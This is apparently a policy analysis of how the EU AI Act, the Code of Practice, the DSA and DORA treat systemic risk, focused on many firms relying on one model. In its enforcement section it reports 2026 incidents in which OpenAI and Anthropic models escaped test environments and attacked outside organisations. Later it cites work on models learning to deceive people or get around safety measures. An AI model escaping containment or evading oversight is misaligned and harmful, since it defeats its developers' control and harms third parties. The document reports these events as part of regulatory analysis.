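In a statement published with the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the chapter said they had written it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. In their view, the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk is that a risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They expected hundreds of models to pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find other ways to keep the rules focused on the frontier.

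The statement is good evidence of what the drafters meant by systemic risk, but weaker evidence of what the law means. The drafters also asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties cover only frontier-specific risks, which they would have had less reason to do if the Act had clearly settled the question.

Civil society groups had objected to this approach since the third draft. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the draft's compulsory list of risks left out harm to fundamental rights, which the Act's definition expressly covers, and bias and discrimination, which Recital 110 mentions. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, complained that the draft had reduced protections for fundamental rights and children to voluntary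 measures in an appendix.

The argument from the definition is incomplete because the definition covers risks to fundamental rights only if they are specific to high-impact capabilities. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* addresses this by disputing the drafters' apparent assumption that risks to human rights don't mainly stem from such capabilities. Whether they do is the more important question, and the answer may vary from one right to another. A very persuasive model might threaten voters' freedom to form their own opinions in a way that older models couldn't, whereas even simple software can discriminate against job applicants.

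The human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) raised a point closer to correlated failure. It found that the third draft partly recognised the ripple effects of combining several models but lacked adequate procedures for dealing with them. The final text still has no such procedures, apart from suggestions like the tools for AI agents. WITNESS responded to the final version in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, complaining that the private sector's interests had taken priority over civil society's requests on fundamental rights.

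One reply to these critics is that, as CSET notes, Measure 2.1 requires providers to look beyond the four specified risks and identify other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. The final wording is also firmer than that of the March draft. Signatories must draw on the examples in Appendix 1, including non-discrimination, when they compile their lists of risks, and they must describe to the AI Office how they did so. A provider that never considered discrimination would therefore breach its commitments.

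The reply only partly succeeds, because considering a risk is a much weaker duty than assessing it. A provider can list discrimination as a risk, conclude that it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, and do no further work on it, an option it doesn't have with cyber offence or weapons.

Restoring discrimination to the compulsory list would help only some of the people affected by correlated failure. The December 2024 entry covered illegal discrimination, so it would probably apply if a shared model rejected older women at all 300 employers. It probably wouldn't apply if the model rejected graduates of one small college, although they could lose access to just as many jobs.

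## What regulators and model providers have done

The Code lets each provider decide whether correlated failure is a systemic risk for its model, so a lot depends on what the AI Office asks providers about. The record of formal enforcement covers only about four months.

For the year before August 2026, the AI Office relied on informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The European Commission still prefers to start with these dialogues and keeps its formal powers for cases where they aren't enough. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, quotes an official who found some smaller providers forthcoming but larger ones hesitant to share information.

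### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include evaluating models, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents.

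The European Commission asked some developers of the most advanced AI models how they stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor how a model is used after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described these questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission didn't send them to other developers of such models because it had already been in close contact with those companies. It sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies.

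A company that doesn't answer gets a second request and can then be fined. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine under the Act as €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

Two incidents from the summer soon dominated the agenda. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could even recall models. The AI Office judged the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests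 about the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews reporting, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists further questions that followed in the autumn: how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since, and whether new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission's reply that it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers.

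Apart from copyright, nearly all of this concerns severe hazard from a single model, mainly loss of control and cyber offence. The public accounts include no question about how many firms depend on a model or whether its errors overlap with those of other models. The question about monitoring use comes closest, since a provider that tracks its customers could work out how many depend on it, but Virkkunen presented monitoring as one of several safety precautions.

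This is fairly weak evidence about the AI Office's view of correlated failure. The requests are confidential, and what is known of them comes from officials and a lawyer for the companies. The order of work is also easy to explain, since any regulator would start with two companies whose agents had just hacked outside organisations, regardless of its views on hiring software.

Even the hacking incidents may fall outside the Act, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research activities. Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubt the rules cover them, while people familiar with the case think they could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption applies, the rules on systemic risk would not cover a clear case of model-level hazard because it happened during testing.

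### Designation for reach, and the Omnibus

The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model for its reach under Article 51(1)(b). A designation should become public, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models. But the best-known models already exceed the compute threshold, so the Commission has had little reason to designate one for its reach. The lack of designations is therefore weak evidence of how the Commission interprets "an impact equivalent".

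Under the EU AI Act, providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to check which of their models qualify for this transition period. The delay matters little for weapons risks, which are greatest in new models, but more for correlated failure, because many firms may still be using the same model they built into their products in 2024 to make decisions.

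The 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, mostly changed dates. They moved the high-risk rules to December 2027 and gave AI systems inside regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the amendments were still being negotiated, concluded that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers to request information from model providers, evaluate their models and demand changes.

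The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would also have made the AI Office the sole supervisor of any AI system whose maker also developed the general-purpose model inside it, and of AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities would have supervised the rest. If OpenAI sold its own hiring product and four independent software makers sold products built on the same OpenAI model, the AI Office would have supervised OpenAI's product and national authorities the other four, although an error in the model could affect all five.

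Limited capacity also constrains the EU's AI Office. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and two other groups have since pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The office is unlikely to start mapping the whole market soon if it struggles to check what one company reports about a single model.

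### What providers' frameworks cover

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories give the AI Office their frameworks and Model Reports, but they have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outsiders therefore mostly have to rely on the companies' own published safety policies.

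The table compares five of these policies as they stood in 2025: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework. Some companies have revised theirs since. "Yes" means the policy sets a capability level at which the company must take extra precautions.

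| Company | CBRN weapons | Cyber offence | AI autonomy or AI research | Manipulation | Discrimination, dependence or shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; others under study | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Under study | Yes | No | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

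The last column has to be read with some caution. Only Google's policy has a threshold for manipulation, but the Code requires every signatory to assess that risk. The other four companies must therefore cover manipulation elsewhere in what they give the AI Office, and they might cover discrimination or dependence there too. Companies also test models for bias and publish some of the results, but they do this outside these policies and for one model at a time.

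OpenAI's policy is the most useful for understanding why correlated failure is missing, because it gives five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely. The harm must be plausible, and capability tests must be able to measure how close it is. It must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way without frontier AI. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

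Help with a biological weapon meets all five criteria. Shared hiring errors are plausible but probably fail the other four, because a capability test can't show how many employers use the model, the harm accumulates slowly over many small decisions, an older model could cause it, and employers could stop using the model. The criteria are sensible for deciding when to hold back a dangerous model, but they allow a company to follow its policy carefully without ever considering correlated failure.

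### The Digital Services Act

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), does base duties on reach. It regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Under Article 33, the Commission designates for these duties any online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, however simple its technology. That threshold is about a tenth of the EU population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes much.

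Article 34 then requires the company to assess "systemic risks" that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. The DSA doesn't define the term, but it names four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination and the freedom and pluralism of the media
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

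The company must repeat the assessment every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. It must also reduce the risks it finds and pay for an independent audit. The article does not limit the duty to risks from the most advanced services, so a provider could not exclude discrimination on the ground that older software also discriminates.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Commission had gained its powers over AI models within the previous month, but it designated ChatGPT because of its reach, under a law about online services.

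Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, over three times the DSA's threshold for designation. That is only part of ChatGPT's audience, since many conversations involve no web search, and it is still unclear whether the risk assessment has to cover them. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" under Article 34 of the DSA. Even if that argument fails, they expect the assessment to cover much of the model itself, because its training and design affect which answers and sources people see.

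If 1% of ChatGPT's search users asked when polling stations close in a European election and all got the same wrong time, about 1.6 million people would be misinformed. The DSA covers this common exposure as a risk to elections, however advanced the model is. If competing chatbots gave the same wrong time, each designated company would still have to assess only its own service.

The EU's Digital Services Act offers two ways to look at risks across services, though neither was designed to detect correlated failure. Regulators publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks, based partly on what companies report. Approved researchers can also demand data from designated services to study systemic risks. With data from several services, researchers could check whether those services give the same wrong answers, as long as they could connect the question to one of the risks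 in Article 34.

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model embedded in a designated platform or search engine is subject to the DSA's rules on risk. Regulators should presume that the company has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Help with biological weapons is probably one such risk, although this is open to dispute because the DSA mentions public security.

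The overlap doesn't help much with the hiring example. OpenAI may sell the model behind ChatGPT to a maker of hiring software, but hiring software is neither a search engine nor a public online platform. If the model made the same kind of error in both products, only the error in ChatGPT would come under the DSA.

### Critical suppliers to finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) comes closest to treating AI as an exposure that many firms share. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025 and covers failures of the technology they rely on. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the supervision of banking, insurance and securities markets, can designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly.

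Whether a supplier is designated as critical depends on how much damage a large failure there would do to financial services, how important the firms that rely on it are, whether they use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. Its technical sophistication isn't a criterion. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities collected the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, assessed the suppliers together with national supervisors, and gave each supplier judged critical a chance to object.

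The registers matter because dependence is often indirect. Suppose ten banks buy access to a model from its developer, 25 buy the same model through a cloud company, and 15 use lending software that has it built in. The developer's customer list would show only ten banks, although 50 depend on the model. Under DORA, the authorities must count indirect reliance through subcontractors, so well-kept registers should give them a count much closer to 50.

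What the banks use the product for also matters. A supplier of training videos might serve 60 banks, any of which could replace it within a week. Another supplier might process payments for 30 banks that would each need 18 months to switch. DORA's criteria would rank the payments supplier higher, whereas a simple count of business users, like the one in the AI Act's Annex XIII, would rank the video supplier higher.

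In November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP among them. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Their absence leaves a smaller gap in oversight than the list suggests, because Google makes its own frontier models and the big cloud companies resell models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon, the authorities oversee Amazon's part in delivering it, but not how Anthropic trains or tests the model.

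At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. The officials gave no timetable.

For now, supervisors oversee AI mostly through the banks that use it. Constantin (2026), in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*, reports that they have been asking banks about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyberattacks. If supervisors asked every large bank such questions, the answers could show how many banks depend on the same model. It isn't known whether supervisors are combining the answers for that purpose.

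DORA is better suited to outages than to shared errors. Its overseers examine the quality of a supplier's service as well as its security and availability, and a model that misjudges borrowers arguably provides poor service. But the test of how easily a bank could replace a supplier can be misleading when models share errors. Suppose one model wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants, and a rival model would wrongly refuse 700 of them. A bank might be able to switch between them in a day, so the first supplier looks easy to replace. Switching would solve an outage, but it would prevent only 300 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals.

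### One error at many banks

Suppose 40 banks in the EU use lending software built on the same model. An update leads the model to treat seasonal income as a sign that a borrower won't repay, so all 40 banks refuse fruit pickers and ski instructors who could easily afford a loan.

Under DORA, banks and other financial firms remain responsible for the risks of the technology they buy, even when the authorities oversee the supplier directly. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so the Act's high-risk rules will also apply to it from December 2027. The software's maker will then have duties on accuracy and testing, and the bank will have duties on human oversight. The national financial supervisor will normally enforce the Act for high-risk systems that banks use in their financial services, so the authority that checks a bank's AI will often also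 know its finances.

Three EU bodies could act at a level above the individual bank. The European Supervisory Authorities could investigate the model's developer if they had designated it, though their recommendations aren't binding on a supplier. The AI Office could question the developer if the error counted as a systemic risk under the AI Act, which is doubtful because an older model could make the same mistake. The European Systemic Risk Board could warn about banks' dependence on the model, a danger its scientific committee has already described, but it can't issue binding orders.

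All of them would first have to notice the problem, and a few hundred extra refusals at each bank are much harder to notice than an outage. The registers would show that the banks share a supplier, but not which decisions the model makes or whether they are wrong.

### One error at many employers

In a second hypothetical case, the same model is inside five hiring products that 300 employers use, and the update leads it to mark down applicants with seasonal jobs on their CVs. The table compares the two cases.

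| Task | 40 banks | 300 employers |
|---|---|---|
| Answering for each decision | The bank | The employer |
| Making sure the product works properly, from December 2027 | The maker of the lending software | The maker of the hiring software |
| Overseeing the model's developer | The AI Office, for systemic risks; the European Supervisory Authorities, if they designate the developer | The AI Office, for systemic risks |
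| Recording which firms depend on which supplier | The banks, in registers that supervisors collect | Nobody |
| Watching for failures across the whole sector | The European Systemic Risk Board | Nobody |

The first three rows are fairly similar. Hiring software is also a high-risk use, and an employer that discriminates unlawfully is liable whether or not it used AI. The difference is in the last two rows. No European authority supervises employers as a system, and no law makes private employers register which AI products they use or which models those products run on. The Act's public database of high-risk systems will list the five hiring products, but not the 300 private employers that use them.

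The Act's *fundamental rights impact assessment* widens the difference. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance will have to complete one before they start using a high-risk system. An ordinary private employer that screens applicants will not have to. The Commission is consulting on a template until 15 January 2027, as Uuk reports. The template could include a question about which general-purpose model a system is built on, which would give authorities some information about shared dependence, but mostly among lenders, insurers and the public sector.

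The makers of hiring software might notice the error, since each sees results from dozens of employers. Mätzler mentions that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, so a maker could report what it found. But the maker has commercial reasons not to, and it could report only on its own product. Only the model's developer supplies all five makers, and it may never see a hiring decision.

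Guidance on who is responsible for systemic risk has so far focused on roles inside a single company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment requiring a provider to decide who oversees a risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who checks that the arrangements work. A provider could fill all four roles well without making anyone responsible for checking whether 300 employers had rejected the same applicant.

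The missing record would not be hard to start, because the five software makers already know their customers and the model they build on. If each filed a yearly list of both, an authority could see that one model was screening applicants for all 300 employers without having to question each employer. It would then know where to test for shared errors. No law currently makes anyone responsible for that testing.

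## Expert reviews and the arguments for each meaning

The main reviews of AI risk use the term "systemic risk" in different ways, and each treats correlated failure differently. Experts disagree, for example, about whether the term covers checking if hundreds of employers reject the same people, a task that nobody in Europe is assigned to do.

### How the academic literature uses the term

For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed academic work on large-scale risks from AI. They searched three databases for papers that mentioned AI together with a phrase such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic harm" or "societal impact". The search returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, and 86 documents passed the final check.

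The team sorted the risks into 13 categories: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. Biological and other weapons come under warfare, and cyber warfare comes under security. No category covers AI systems failing together. The closest is economy, which includes instability in the financial system.

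Correlated failure appears instead in a separate list of 50 *sources* of risk. Five of them clearly concern links or shared dependence:

- algorithmic monoculture
- common platforms that become central points of failure
- dependence on AI providers that customers can't easily replace
- connections between AI networks, through which a problem in one part can cascade
- heavy reliance on AI in critical sectors such as finance and healthcare

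The connections between networks are a route for contagion, while the other four mostly describe common exposure. The sources also include help with weapons, for example "weaponization capabilities". The taxonomy therefore treats a shared hiring model and a model that helps terrorists as two routes to large-scale harm rather than as rival definitions of systemic risk.

The figure of five out of 50 is weak evidence of how much shared dependence matters, because Uuk and colleagues recorded what the literature discusses without judging how plausible it is, and they worked from a rapid first reading. Their search phrases also favoured papers about the scale of harm, and the search would have missed any paper on monoculture or correlated errors that used none of those phrases.

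The team adopted the AI Act's definition, partly because they expected it to set a global precedent, and noted that finance uses the term differently. They applied the definition loosely, including pollution and harm to animals, which don't obviously depend on frontier capabilities. They concluded that systemic risks, like climate change, rarely have a single source and usually build up gradually, which is truer of shared hiring errors than of a biological attack.

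### A survey about remedies

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts how well 27 measures would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN weapons, and bias and discrimination. Reporting incidents and sharing security information rated highest, with 70–91% of the experts, depending on the risk, agreeing that it would work. The figures were 70–86% for pre-release risk assessments and 62–87% for pre-release outside audits.

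The experts gave these ratings on the assumption that the law would require each measure and competent regulators would oversee it. Only about six of the 76 worked in industry.

The survey can't test the Act's definition of systemic risk, because the researchers took the four risks from the Act. They didn't set out to learn whether experts would call these risks systemic or would add others. Every measure was also one for a model's provider to take, so the results can't show whether experts would have preferred action by public authorities, such as keeping a register of which firms depend on which model.

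### An international review and a Californian law

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places none of the Code of Practice's four specified risks under its "systemic" heading. It lists biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Its glossary describes systemic risks as arising from changes in behaviour, organisations and society "rather than directly from AI capabilities". This is nearly the reverse of the Act's definition, and the glossary notes the difference.

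Correlated failure appears in the chapter on risk management, also outside the "systemic" heading, as one of the things that make AI hard to govern. The chapter covers both reliance on one model and weaknesses shared by different developers' models.

A year earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) did count "market concentration and single points of failure" as a systemic risk. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response from the field of system safety, lists the report's other five: effects on the labour market, a global divide in AI research, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement. The topic of single points of failure probably moved because the 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and nothing suggests that new evidence had made them look less dangerous. The 2025 edition had found little research on predicting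 or preventing them, and no established way to model their effects.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates hazards like those in the EU's Code but calls them "catastrophic risk". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human intervention, and models that evade control. A California Assembly analysis of the bill puts the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Either must result from a single incident, so thousands of wrong rejections spread over a year would not count, however large the total loss.

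| Danger | EU Code of Practice | 2026 international report | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use (biological and chemical) | Catastrophic |
| Cyberattacks | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use | Catastrophic, if the model acts without meaningful human intervention |
| Manipulation | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use | Not named |
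| Loss of control | Specified systemic risk | Malfunction | Catastrophic |
| Disruption of the labour market | At most an example to consider, under economic security | Systemic | Not named |
| Many firms relying on one model | A factor that can add to a risk | An obstacle to risk management | Not named |

California lawmakers regulate model-level hazard without calling it systemic. But in the EU, a provider's legal duties to assess and reduce risks depend on what counts as systemic.

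### The case for a wider meaning

Hacker and colleagues, who locate systemic risk in how the parts of a system interact, draw four features of it from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems: large scale, collective harm that can exceed the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complex connections that let failures cascade. They then describe four levels at which AI can create it:

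- **Single-model:** so many organisations adopt one model that its failure disrupts them all.
- **Multi-model:** several models fail together, for example because they learned from similar data or because AI agents influence each other.
- **Model and platform:** a large online platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces. One example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale.
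- **Model and institution:** public bodies or financial firms build a model into important decisions. A policing model that learns from biased records, for example, can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods.

The name "single-model" is misleading because this level concerns wide dependence on one model, not how dangerous the model's capabilities are. An ordinary model that screens applicants for 300 employers fits this level well, but a frontier model that helps one small group build a weapon has no obvious place on any of the four levels. The "wider" meaning is therefore wider only in some respects. Hacker and colleagues don't want to drop weapons from the law, and their proposed definition would still cover grave harm to public health and security, but their levels describe a different danger.

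Older models are important to their argument. They cite ageing AI systems in banks that keep failing because of accumulated shortcuts in the software. They also point out that if progress stalled and many models performed about equally well, it would be unclear which counted as "most advanced", but the dangers would be the same.

A wide definition may exclude too little. Hacker and colleagues applied their framework to large-scale discrimination, false information from AI and environmental damage, and all three qualified. They exclude isolated errors, even very serious ones, such as ChatGPT falsely linking a Norwegian man to the murder of children. But the four features have no thresholds, so cases between one such error and millions of them are hard to classify. A regulator would still have to decide how many people a shared hiring model must shut out before the harm becomes systemic.

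### Carey's objection to the category itself

Carey argues that the Act uses systemic risk as a legal category for uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do. The compute threshold is precise but doesn't identify any particular danger.

One of Carey's parallels is an EU rule on fishing nets that was meant to protect stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned whether it was wise to catch the large ones instead. A rule can stay in force after scientists begin to doubt its basis, and the science of AI risk is much less settled than that of fish stocks.

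The Act does not settle what counts as systemic risk, so providers help to define it. Carey expects this to favour dangers that engineers can measure, and sees the demotion of fundamental rights in the Code's third draft as an example. The drafters said they were keeping to frontier risks. Both explanations could be true, since a company can usually test a capability more easily than an effect on people's rights.

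Carey objects to the Act's focus on models because a product can fall into the lightest category while running on a systemic-risk model. But Carey concedes that extra duties for firms building such products could overburden small companies and split up the work of managing risk. Each firm would also still see only its own product's errors.

Supporters of the wider meaning can use only part of this criticism. Carey thinks the Act's category is already too vague, partly because it is meant to include fundamental rights. Removing the link to frontier capabilities would make it even broader.

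### The case for a narrower meaning

A single model may be enough to cause the gravest harms. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that advanced models can be dangerous because of their underlying capabilities, whatever their intended use, and that the danger can begin during development. Someone might steal an unreleased model to speed up work on a weapon, or the model might escape its developer's control. They give the example of a tool that evaluates job candidates, which is high-risk because of its use, whereas the model underneath may become dangerous during training if it learns to deceive people or get around safety measures.

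A definition based on how many people use a model would miss hazards from unreleased models, because such models have no customers. One such case occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. Defenders of the wider meaning can accept this and still reply that it justifies regulating such hazards, as California does, but not calling them systemic.

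The narrower meaning also fits what a provider can control. Suppose two companies' models each wrongly reject 5% of good applicants, and the second model also rejects 10% of the good applicants whom the first rejects. Of the good applicants assessed by both models, 0.5% are then rejected by both. If an update to the second model raises the overlap from 10% to 60%, the share rejected by both rises sixfold to 3%, even though the first company has changed nothing and still measures a 5% error rate in its own tests.

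*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which examines British rules on keeping financial services running, makes the same point about the firms that buy AI. A firm should consider correlation across its sector when judging how easily it could replace a model, but no single firm can fully observe that correlation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers find it hard to monitor everything their models are used for.

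This argument is strong for errors that different companies' models share, but weaker when everyone depends on one model. In that case the provider controls the error rate and the timing of updates, and knows who its direct customers are, at least. If 300 employers all use a model that wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants, halving its error rate also halves the share of good applicants whom all 300 reject, from 5% to 2.5%. The 2025 edition of the international report suggests remedies of this kind for single points of failure, including technical standards, audits and reporting.

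Better models would only partly solve the problem, however, because all 300 employers would still make the same errors as one another, and the provider can't arrange for some of them to use a rival's model. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* makes the related point that an AI system's reliability is not the same as its safety.

A narrow rule is also easier to enforce, because it covers few companies. The chairs who oversaw the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 providers. Carey reports that about 25 models had passed the Act's compute threshold by 2025, while 63 had reached a tenth of it by the end of 2024. A lower threshold would therefore have covered many more models. Supporters of the wider meaning can answer that a small number of models already support products in healthcare, finance and education. Supervisors could therefore learn a lot about shared dependence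 by questioning the same few companies, though they would still miss a specialised hiring vendor with an old model.

Qureshi and colleagues read the Code as evidence that lawmakers put CBRN risks at the core of systemic risk, but independent experts drafted it after lawmakers had passed the Act, so it is better evidence of the drafters' views. A narrow meaning also doesn't guarantee good coverage of CBRN risks. For example, there are doubts about whether the protein-design model ESM3 counts as general-purpose.

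### Separating the risk from the duties

Hacker and colleagues propose a compromise that separates the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which providers have to act. Lawmakers could then choose those providers by training compute, test scores, release date or company size.

The table shows what would change if lawmakers removed the link to frontier capabilities from the definition but still imposed the duties only on frontier providers. It assumes that the harm is significant, that all the models are general-purpose, and that courts would accept the most likely reading of the current definition, under which a risk must be significantly higher for advanced models.

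| Case | Present definition | Definition without the link to frontier capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model helps with a weapon | The provider must assess the risk | No change |
| 300 employers share a frontier model | The provider can argue that an older model would do the same harm | The provider loses that argument and must assess the risk |
| 300 employers share an older model | Not a systemic risk | A systemic risk, but no provider has to assess it |
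| Two companies' models reject the same people | Probably not a systemic risk | Still doubtful, because the shared errors don't spread along one value chain |

The second row shows the main practical gain. In the third row, the law would no longer imply that the older model is harmless, but applicants would be no better protected. Some of the suggested criteria would work against the aim. For example, a rule covering only models released after a certain date would exempt the older models that Hacker and colleagues say can cause systemic risk. A criterion counting how many important decisions depend on a model would suit their argument better, and the proposal does not rule one out.

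A drawback of the compromise is that frontier providers would have to assess a longer list of risks, some of them hard to measure. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that during the negotiations over the Code, a focus on fundamental rights threatened to bring providers more uncertainty and costs that were harder to calculate. The AI Office, which already has too few staff by one think tank's estimate, would have more assessments to check. Lawmakers could limit the burden by asking providers only for what they can know, such as their direct customers, their update schedule and their model's error rate on common tasks.

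Even then, somebody would have to combine the answers from different providers and test their models against each other. Financial law gives that kind of work to a body that watches the whole system, separate from the supervisors who check each bank. The compromise doesn't create a similar body for AI.
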